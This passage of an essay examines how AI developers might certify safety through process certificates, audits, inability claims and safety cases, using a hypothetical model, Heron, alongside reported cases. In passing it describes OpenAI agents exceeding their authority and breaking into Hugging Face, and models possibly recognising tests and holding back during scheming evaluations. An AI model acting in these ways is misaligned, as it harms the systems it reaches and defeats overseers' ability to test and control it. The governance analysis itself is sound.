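### Whether having to look changes decisions

Supporters of process certificates reply that executives act differently when they have to look at the results. A chief executive who must certify that she has read them will probably ask about run 137. Once she has a written answer, she will find it harder to approve the release and later claim that nobody warned her. Many companies covered by Sarbanes-Oxley ask junior managers to sign smaller certificates before the chief executive signs hers, which gives each manager a chance to object.

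OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a test of this reply. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model's public release, which it had planned for October. The Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The company seems to have followed its procedure, seen a bad result and changed its plans at considerable cost.

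The case supports the value of testing, because OpenAI could hardly have acted on this behaviour without finding it. It is weaker evidence for certificates, because no executive had to certify the tests and the company had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the public and the authorities were watching the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without these pressures.

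If OpenAI had instead released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, its chief executive could still have truthfully certified that the company had completed its safety tests and reviewed the results. He would have had to say something different only if the certificate included the findings, such as how often the model had exceeded its authority. A certificate that gives the worst results therefore puts more pressure on a release decision than one that only lists the tests.

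Staff may also find a warning sign and not act on it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the agents' messages in June and advised against stopping the test. To get such warnings to more senior people, Section 302 requires executives to tell the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses. Heron's chief executive could similarly certify that she had given the board a list of every unresolved safety alert, and she would have to ask for that list before she could truthfully sign.

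SB 53 helps here by protecting employees who report serious dangers or violations. A chief executive who certifies that her staff ran all the tests risks being reported by an engineer who knows that they didn't.

### How much an outside auditor can confirm

An engineer may stay silent, and a company that checks its own records has an interest in finding them complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts examine developers' confidential information. The auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, so a company could not pass just by following a weak framework perfectly.

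They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not only the models it sells, because a model can do harm before release. Such an audit might have looked at the software store that OpenAI's agents used, which a test of the finished product would have missed.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the organisation.

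- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for developers of the most advanced models.
- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Level 3 is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- Level 4 is not feasible yet either. At this level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

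So an auditor who confirms Heron's certificate today cannot rule out that the company deceived her. If engineers had deleted the record of run 137, she might well find a complete and consistent log of the other runs. Financial auditors have the same problem with forged invoices, but they can ask a company's bank how much money is in the account. An AI auditor has few outsiders to ask, because most of the evidence about Heron is on the developer's computers.

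Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails. A related rule in the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report within seven days of finding that its earlier approval is no longer valid. Without such a rule, a hospital could keep displaying an annual certificate for eleven months after it had stopped being reliable.

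It also matters who pays the auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned large consulting fees from the company whose accounts it approved. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, new ways of paying for audits, and a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created for accountants. The FRONTIER Act would forbid payments that depend on the result. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, although a verifier could lose its licence for approving inadequate safeguards. That protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, since no small firm could pay for a catastrophe, but it leaves the person who signs with much less to lose than the people who rely on her.

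### Readers who take an audit for a guarantee

Accountants have known for decades that the public expects more from an audit than auditors claim to provide, and they call the difference the expectation gap. An auditor gives reasonable assurance that accounts are free from material misstatement. She checks samples and can miss a well-hidden fraud even if she does everything right.

No audit can provide absolute assurance that accounts are free of material errors or fraud. When Epstein and Geiger (1994) surveyed American investors for *Investor Views of Audit Assurance*, about 47% wanted that level of assurance for material errors and over 70% wanted it for fraud.

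Readers are only partly to blame for the gap. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, Porter (1993) surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand and attributed about 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations. About half came from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the standards did not require, and the remaining 16% came from auditors' perceived failure to meet existing standards. Clearer explanations can correct unreasonable expectations, but closing the rest of the gap requires better standards and better audits.

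The same problem could be worse for AI. Someone who reads that a company's accounts have passed an audit has at least a rough idea of what accounts are. A hospital manager who reads that Heron has "passed a level 1 audit" may think level 1 is the best, and may not know that the auditors relied heavily on what the developer told them. If the chief executive knows that customers read the certificate this way and lets her sales staff encourage it, she misleads them by signing it, even though every sentence in it is true.

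She could add a line saying that the certificate covers only the tests and does not show that Heron is safe, but this would help only the readers who reach it. Gray, Turner, Coram and Mock (2011) held group discussions with people who use company accounts and found that many of them value the auditor's report without reading it. They check whether it is there and whether the auditor approved. The warning should therefore be in the title, which everyone reads. "Record of safety tests completed on Heron 3.1" is a weaker claim than "Safety certificate", and the company's advertisements should use the same words.

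## Certifying that a model lacks a specified ability

In an inability claim, the signatory states that the model cannot do a specified dangerous task under stated conditions. For example, a water company that runs its pumps by computer may want to know whether Heron could help someone stop them, as well as which tests its developer completed. The claim is about the model, so it is false if the model can do the task under those conditions, however carefully the staff followed their procedure. Signing it requires less than signing an outcome certificate, because the signatory doesn't have to predict whether anyone will attack the waterworks.

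### The parts of a bounded claim

Suppose the lawyer drafts "Heron cannot help anyone to attack a water supply." No evidence could support this claim, because "anyone" includes foreign intelligence services, "help" includes correcting the spelling in a ransom note, and the claim has no time limit. The chief executive can make it testable by specifying five things.

| Part | Wording in the certificate | Problem if she leaves it out |
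|---|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3.1, with its filters switched off | The tests might concern an older model, or only the filters |
| Task | Stopping the pumps at a waterworks that meets the national security standard | "Attack" could mean anything from a rude email to a poisoned reservoir |
| Actor | A person with a technical job but no training in security | The claim covers intelligence services |
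| Tools and budget | Tools on public sale, $1,000 and four weeks | Testers would have to try unlimited computing time |
| Date | 1 March to 31 August | The claim covers tools that people will build in ten years |

The sentence then reads: "Between 1 March and 31 August, a person with a technical job but no security training cannot use Heron 3.1 to stop the pumps at a waterworks that meets the national security standard, even with $1,000, four weeks, tools anyone can buy, and Heron's filters switched off."

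The developer could test this by building a copy of a waterworks, recruiting 300 engineers and data analysts, and giving each of them Heron and $1,000. If none of them stops the pumps, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 such people would succeed. "Cannot" is still slightly too strong, so an honest signatory would replace it with this figure. She also has to assume that no tool released between March and August will change the result.

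Each limit in the certificate excludes some possible actors. The water company may be more afraid of a gang with ten years' experience, which this certificate does not cover. A developer could also narrow the claim until it was true but useless, for example by certifying only that Heron cannot help a novice with $5 and one afternoon. It is therefore better for the signatory to take the actor from a published scale than to invent one that suits the model.

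### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and from AISI. The template uses a scale with seven kinds of attacker. A non-technical novice might be a disgruntled worker, and a technical non-expert might be a data analyst. A cybersecurity apprentice ranks above both and has one to three years of professional experience. The highest level is a state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. A model gives "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform like someone higher on the scale. In the worked example, the developer argues that its model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws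 in critical infrastructure.

The developer first divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It has to test at least the easiest scenarios, on the theory that a model unable to help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. This is truer of people than of models, which sometimes solve a hard problem and fail an easy one. The list of scenarios may also have gaps, because governments keep some methods of attack secret. For kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, the template relies on monitoring, a plan for revising the argument and a plan for taking the model offline, rather than trying to show inability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the staff can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

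Next, the developer replaces each scenario with proxy tasks, which testers can safely give the model and which should indicate how it would do in the real scenario. The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver searches a computer system for hidden text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To decide which score would be dangerous, the developer ideally has people at different levels of the scale try the same puzzles without the model.

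The step from puzzles to real harm is the hardest to defend. The certificate depends on the inference that a model which fails the puzzles would also fail to attack a real waterworks. Showing that people who solve the puzzles are good hackers may be easy, but it doesn't support that inference. A real waterworks may have an old password or an employee who clicks on a malicious link, and the puzzles may include neither. Goemans and colleagues add that testing skills separately can miss what a model can do by combining them, and that volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals. They also suggest that outsiders check the choice of puzzles, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to choose ones its model fails.

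Testers can have the model work alone, work with hints from a person, or help a person who does the work. Testing only the last would miss an attacker who builds a program in which the model carries out the steps by itself. The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which is difficult.

Finally, the developer works back from the results to the claim. The template treats each statement in the argument as either true or false, which its designers acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the argument has five steps, and each has a 95% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the chief executive would need to be about 99% sure of each step. If a step failed, the claim might still be true, but she would no longer have grounds for making it.

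A model could also pass and still do a lot of damage. The template measures whether a model raises an attacker's skill, so it might miss one that lets an experienced criminal attack 1,000 waterworks in the time one attack used to take. It also does not cover a model that attacks on its own. Goemans and colleagues called that idea speculative in 2024, but it has since happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI describes the template as a proof of concept and says a full argument would also have to cover matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training.

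### A laboratory trial with beginners

One way to check a proxy is to compare it with something closer to the real task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, run between June and August 2025 with 153 people from the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

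For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that carried the gene for a glowing protein. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

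Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Models at the time already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so anyone using those tests as a proxy would have expected far more of the people with models to succeed. For a safety certificate, a proxy that exaggerates danger is better than one that understates it, because it leads only to unnecessary caution.

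But the trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

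The trial can't support a claim about the models of 2026. Its participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The models were especially weak at assembling DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. A newer model that gets the sequences right would remove that obstacle, and Hong and colleagues report that specialised biology systems already make far fewer such errors. Users have also improved. The participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

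An executive could still honestly certify that, in the summer of 2025, 77 beginners with these models did not complete the work significantly more often than 76 beginners without them. But she would mislead readers if she used that statement to certify a model released a year later.

### Two weapons thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's claims about weapons had begun to weaken before the trial started. According to the Claude Opus 4 *System card* of May 2025, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require stricter safeguards under its policy at the time.

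By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of these kinds. CB-2 concerns new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached.

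The evidence for CB-1 comes largely from similar models. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5 as having these capabilities in July, and Opus 5.5 is an upgrade of it. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's thresholds, adds that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached the threshold earlier, because it could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. Treating a model as having an ability is a precaution that Anthropic can take without proof that any beginner has succeeded. If the model lacks the ability, some honest biologists will have their questions blocked for no good reason.

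A mistake about CB-2 would be more serious. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 falls short because its results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and because it still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. Named weaknesses are better evidence than a low total score, since other specialists can look for the same faults. But the argument depends on the earlier verdict, so if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too.

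In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi accepts this kind of comparison only if the newer model's lower price and higher speed do not change the answer. They might, because a claim that a model lacks an ability assumes a certain budget. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A poisoner with $1,000 could therefore get about two-thirds more work out of Opus 5.5, even if it were no more capable than Opus 5.

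The CB-2 threshold has also changed. Anthropic's policy once described it in terms of help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the newer wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could meet the old description but not the new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was still below CB-2. An executive who certifies that a model lacks CB-2 capabilities should therefore quote the full definition.

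### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

In cybersecurity, OpenAI stopped relying on showing that its models fell below its High capability threshold. It announced that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'", and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. It still claimed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of the higher Critical threshold.

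That claim lasted until 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on 1 September it announced that Astra did.

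OpenAI had several kinds of evidence by then. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, staff made a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser when the browser opened a file. It also turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control.

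Because a few successes prove an ability, OpenAI needed only 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding.

On 7 August, an executive could also have written that OpenAI had not shown Astra to be Critical. That would have been true, but many readers would have taken it as reassurance. "We cannot rule it out" was more honest, and the company acted on it by tightening its controls before it had proof. But if a developer wrote that about every model, customers could no longer tell which ones worried its staff.

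### Whether inability claims fail when people need them most

Critics can argue from this record that inability claims work only for models that nobody considers dangerous. Anthropic's recent models support this argument. Opus 5 launched in July with fairly relaxed restrictions because Anthropic had found it less capable of exploiting security flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. Two months later, the company considered Opus 5.5 comparable to Mythos 5.1 and gave it stricter safeguards. Zvi attributed the weakness of Opus 5 partly to Anthropic's decision not to train it on cyber tasks, and predicted that this approach "won't work for long". Anthropic's assessments of its smaller models also changed. In June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological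 weapons, but it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

None of this made the earlier claims false. Opus 5 was no better at hacking in September than in July. But a leading developer can make fewer and fewer such claims about its newest model, the one that worries people most.

A defender of certification would answer that the signatory can choose a higher threshold or a less capable actor. Anthropic raised the threshold when it stopped denying that its models could help with known weapons but continued to deny that they could replace the experts needed for new ones. In the same document, Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its own research scientists. Choosing a less capable actor may work for a while in biology, where a beginner still has to keep cells alive by hand. It works badly for cyberattacks, because a model that needs only a general goal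 may accomplish nearly as much for a novice as for a professional.

The defender is right that these claims remain useful, especially for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but they should reassure a hospital less. "Heron cannot invent a new nerve agent" may be true of a model that gives clear instructions for making a known one. OpenAI also has no threshold above Critical, and the higher thresholds are harder to test because nobody has an answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The first model it assessed this way, Mythos Preview, had already reached the top score on many of the tests, so those results could no longer support a claim that it lacked the abilities tested.

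An inability claim can still be very useful to a company whose models are well behind the leaders. If Heron failed even the easy puzzles with every harness its testers tried, the chief executive would have better grounds for her certificate than OpenAI's chief executive had for any similar certificate about Astra.

### "Cannot" and "is prevented from"

A developer may tell customers that a model "cannot" do something dangerous when the model has the ability but filters block its use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable is on general sale, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An executive who certified that Fable "cannot" do those tasks would be applying the word to tasks that the same model can do as Mythos.

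An executive needs tests run without safeguards to show that a model lacks an ability, and attempts to get past the safeguards to show that they prevent misuse. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose measuring how much effort getting past them takes, then using the result to estimate how much the model would increase the risk of misuse.

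A model may also be only partly prevented from using an ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch requests the model doesn't refuse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on security tasks without the safeguards in the customer version, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic sends most of its customers' cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5, so whether the model is prevented from doing such work will depend on the user.

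A company can change a model's safeguards overnight without changing the model itself. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This may well have been sensible, but companies mostly hear from the customers whose work they block. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned when it announced Astra's limits that the safeguards might interrupt even work unrelated to security. A signatory should expect pressure to loosen the safeguards and should state their current settings in the certificate.

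Safeguards may also work too late. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists, but only after they had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

Heron's chief executive could keep the two claims separate by writing: "Heron can explain how to make this toxin. Our filters stopped 297 of 300 attempts by paid experts to get the explanation. Customers in our verified research programme use Heron without these filters." A hospital would then know what it was relying on, though her sales staff would strongly dislike the statement.

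### How long a true claim stays true

"On 1 March, with the tools then on sale, no one in our trial could stop the pumps" will still be true in ten years. But the water company wants to know about next month, and a claim that runs until 31 August can become false even if Heron doesn't change. Better harnesses, cheaper computing, or another company's product that supplies what Heron lacks can all make it false. Suppose Heron can guide a beginner through every step of making a virus except designing the DNA. If a biology company starts selling a tool in June that designs it correctly, a beginner could use the two together, and Heron's developer may not hear about the tool until July.

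A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can respond to this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Heron's staff could likewise repeat the tests every three months, and sooner if a much better harness appears. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques. If Heron fails a retest, the company should tell everyone who relied on the certificate.

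The developer can use its old models to decide how long a certificate should last. If Heron 2 passed a test in January but failed the same test in October with the tools available by then, a year is too long for Heron 3.1's certificate. Three months would be more prudent, though a breakthrough could still make the certificate false within a week.

If the weights are public, an expiry date protects the signatory more than anyone else, because people keep their copies of the model after the certificate lapses on 31 August. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect the argument for such a model to require more foresight. The chief executive would have to believe that Heron will still be too weak with the harnesses and computing prices of 2030, and she could reasonably believe that only if it falls far short today. Otherwise, she should state in the certificate that the claim may become false after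 August and that the company will be unable to recall the model.

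## Certifying a safety argument

A hospital that wants to use Heron to calculate doses needs to know how often it gets a dose wrong, who checks its answers, and why anyone should expect the checks to work, as well as what the model is too weak to do. A safety case combines this information in a single argument that a signatory can attest to as a whole.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, as did the construction industry, for high-rise flats, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that detailed rules tend to fall behind a fast-changing industry. The regulator therefore sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal.

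### A small example

Suppose 40 hospitals want to use Heron for dosing, and their regulator will accept at most one wrong dose reaching a patient for every 10,000 answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as something that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. Heron's safety case also needs assumptions and an honest list of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument.

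| Part | In Heron's dosing case |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Until 31 August, fewer than one in 10,000 answers will lead to a patient getting a wrong dose |
| Subclaims | Heron gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong; pharmacists catch at least nine in ten of its mistakes |
| Argument | If at most a tenth of the mistakes get past the pharmacists, the rate for patients is below 1/1,000 × 1/10 |
| Evidence | Heron answered 3,000 typical questions without an error; pharmacists caught 190 of 200 wrong doses planted by researchers |
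| Assumptions | The hospitals' questions will resemble those 3,000, and a pharmacist will check every answer |
| Defeater | Heron's own mistakes may look more plausible than the planted ones |

The evidence supports each subclaim with about 95% confidence. To deal with the defeater, the company shows the pharmacists 50 wrong doses that earlier versions of Heron gave, and they catch only 40. If a fifth of Heron's mistakes get past them, the lowest limit the company can support for patients is 1/1,000 × 1/5, or one in 5,000, which is twice what the regulator allows. The earlier test results are still correct, but they no longer support the main claim. The company could have a second pharmacist check each answer and test whether that helps, or give up the claim.

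### Three sentences to sign

The chief executive could sign any of these sentences about the dosing case:

- "We have written a safety case for this use, and it is attached."
- "Experts from outside the company have reviewed the safety case."
- "The conclusion of the safety case is true."

Anyone can confirm the first sentence by opening the attachment. The second means little unless she adds what the reviewers saw and what they concluded, because experts can review a case and reject it. The third is an outcome certificate, and too many wrong doses before the end of August would make it false. If she certified that the argument is sound, as the lawyer first suggested, she would be claiming even more, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

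In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe anyway, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An official could truthfully have signed the first sentence about the Nimrod. If he had trusted QinetiQ, he might have signed the second sincerely, though hardly anyone would call QinetiQ's work a review.

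A proper review of a safety case takes time. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing one published case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind said a model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its situation to do that, and Gemini did not have both.

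The reviewers questioned whether causing severe harm requires stealth at all. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was arguing about a model that acts deliberately. But they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, and DeepMind had little more than an analogy with human employees to suggest otherwise.

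The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. An executive who certifies that a safety case exists should therefore state which decision it supported.

DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from published documents. ITPro reports that OpenAI has promised its four outside evaluators much more, including source code, training data and conversations with engineers. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. This should improve the evidence for a safety case, but someone would still have to review the argument built on it.

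### Proposals for AI developers

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out four arguments a developer could make: that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it were able to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, describes how a developer might put a case together and what still had to happen before such cases could guide decisions. AISI also made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers have since written templates, including the one for cyberattacks.

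Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, object that this work mostly considers a model's dangerous abilities apart from any particular use. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has parts for the general-purpose model, for models trained for one purpose, for the whole system around them, and for ethical trade-offs. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors need to know that it will not unnecessarily recommend a blood-pressure-raising drug for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. That clinical claim depends on the technical claim that the system's training penalised such recommendations, so both belong in the same argument. Only the hospitals know their wards, so no single executive would have grounds to attest to the whole argument for Heron.

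On 28 September 2026, OpenAI stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. It said these documents should ideally be safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines did not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

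Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI's researchers had to link every research job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case. A week later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its chief executive and president went further in a proposal reported on 1 December. They asked that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability, but left open who would enforce this.

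OpenAI is unlikely to have met its September ideal for every research job in six weeks, so some of the documents it now calls safety cases are probably more modest. This is a good reason to attach the case to the certificate, so readers can judge it themselves.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose that a fuller case for Heron has ten subclaims, that the conclusion needs all of them, and that experts are 95% sure of each. The doubts accumulate as they did in the five-step argument about cyberattacks. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

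0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

They may well not be independent, since one bad assumption could undermine several of them. But the chance that at least one is false can never be greater than the individual chances added together:

P(at least one is false) ≤ 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

If each of ten subclaims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is at least 50%, however the doubts about them are related. It is exactly 50% if no two subclaims can be false together, and 95% if they are either all true or all false, for example because they all depend on the same test log being genuine.

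If a safety argument has ten subclaims, 95% confidence in the whole argument requires about 99.5% confidence in each subclaim. Assuming that the subclaims are independent makes almost no difference, because the combined confidence is 95.1% (0.995^10) with that assumption and at least 95% without it.

The conclusion can be true even if a subclaim is false. In the dosing example, suppose Heron gets one dose in 800 wrong, which makes the first subclaim false, but the pharmacists catch 19 in every 20 mistakes. Then only one answer in 16,000 leads to a wrong dose, well within the regulator's limit. If the steps of the argument are valid, a 60% chance that all the subclaims are true makes the conclusion at least 60% likely. An executive who is more confident than that needs another reason, and she should put it in the case.

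A developer can reduce doubt by giving two arguments for the same conclusion. If each has a 20% chance of failing and they fail independently, both fail only 4% of the time. DeepMind's case had two such arguments, because Gemini needed to lack only one of the two abilities, but they may not have been independent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepMind tested for both abilities with the same method, using simplified tasks in place of the real danger. If Gemini had recognised the tests and held back, both arguments could have failed together, and the doubt could have been close to 20%.

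### Where the percentages come from

The experts' 95% is a judgment, and small changes to it greatly change confidence in the whole argument. With ten independent subclaims, 90% confidence in each gives about 35% confidence that all ten are true, while 99% gives about 90%. Few people can reliably say whether they are 90% or 99% sure that a set of puzzles represents real cyberattacks.

The total also depends on how the writer divides the argument. If she merges the ten subclaims into five and the experts still give each one 95%, her total rises from 60% to 77%, though she has learned nothing new about the model.

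In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), a team led by Stephen Barrett tried to put such figures on an argument that a model was too weak to help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to express confidence as a number, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. They also had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. This makes the estimates easier for others to repeat, but they could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

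Two reviewers of DeepMind's case had a similar experience when they used a formal method to measure how strongly each test result supported the claims. The exercise made them examine the evidence carefully, but they called the outputs "not directly useful". For now, such numbers are more useful for finding the weakest step in a case than for including in a certificate. The chief executive could instead name the subclaim her experts trust least and attach their reasons.

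### Arguing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to build safe systems, so in her view safety specialists contribute most by trying to show that a system is unsafe. An AI company also has a financial incentive to conclude that its model is safe, because it loses money with every week of delay.

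According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Industries adopted them mainly because they looked sensible.

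Defenders reply that a good case includes a search for its own weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a case is coherent only because its writers have left out awkward facts, defined the system too narrowly or played down an expert's dissent. These are useful questions, but the people who wrote the case are badly placed to answer them.

Clymer and colleagues suggested a stronger remedy, in which officials would also review a risk case, which is an argument that the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But it also notes that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using both. Heron's chief executive could pay a second team to write the best argument against release, and attach it to her certificate.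 In the dosing case, that team would have had strong reason to ask whether Heron's mistakes look more plausible than planted ones.

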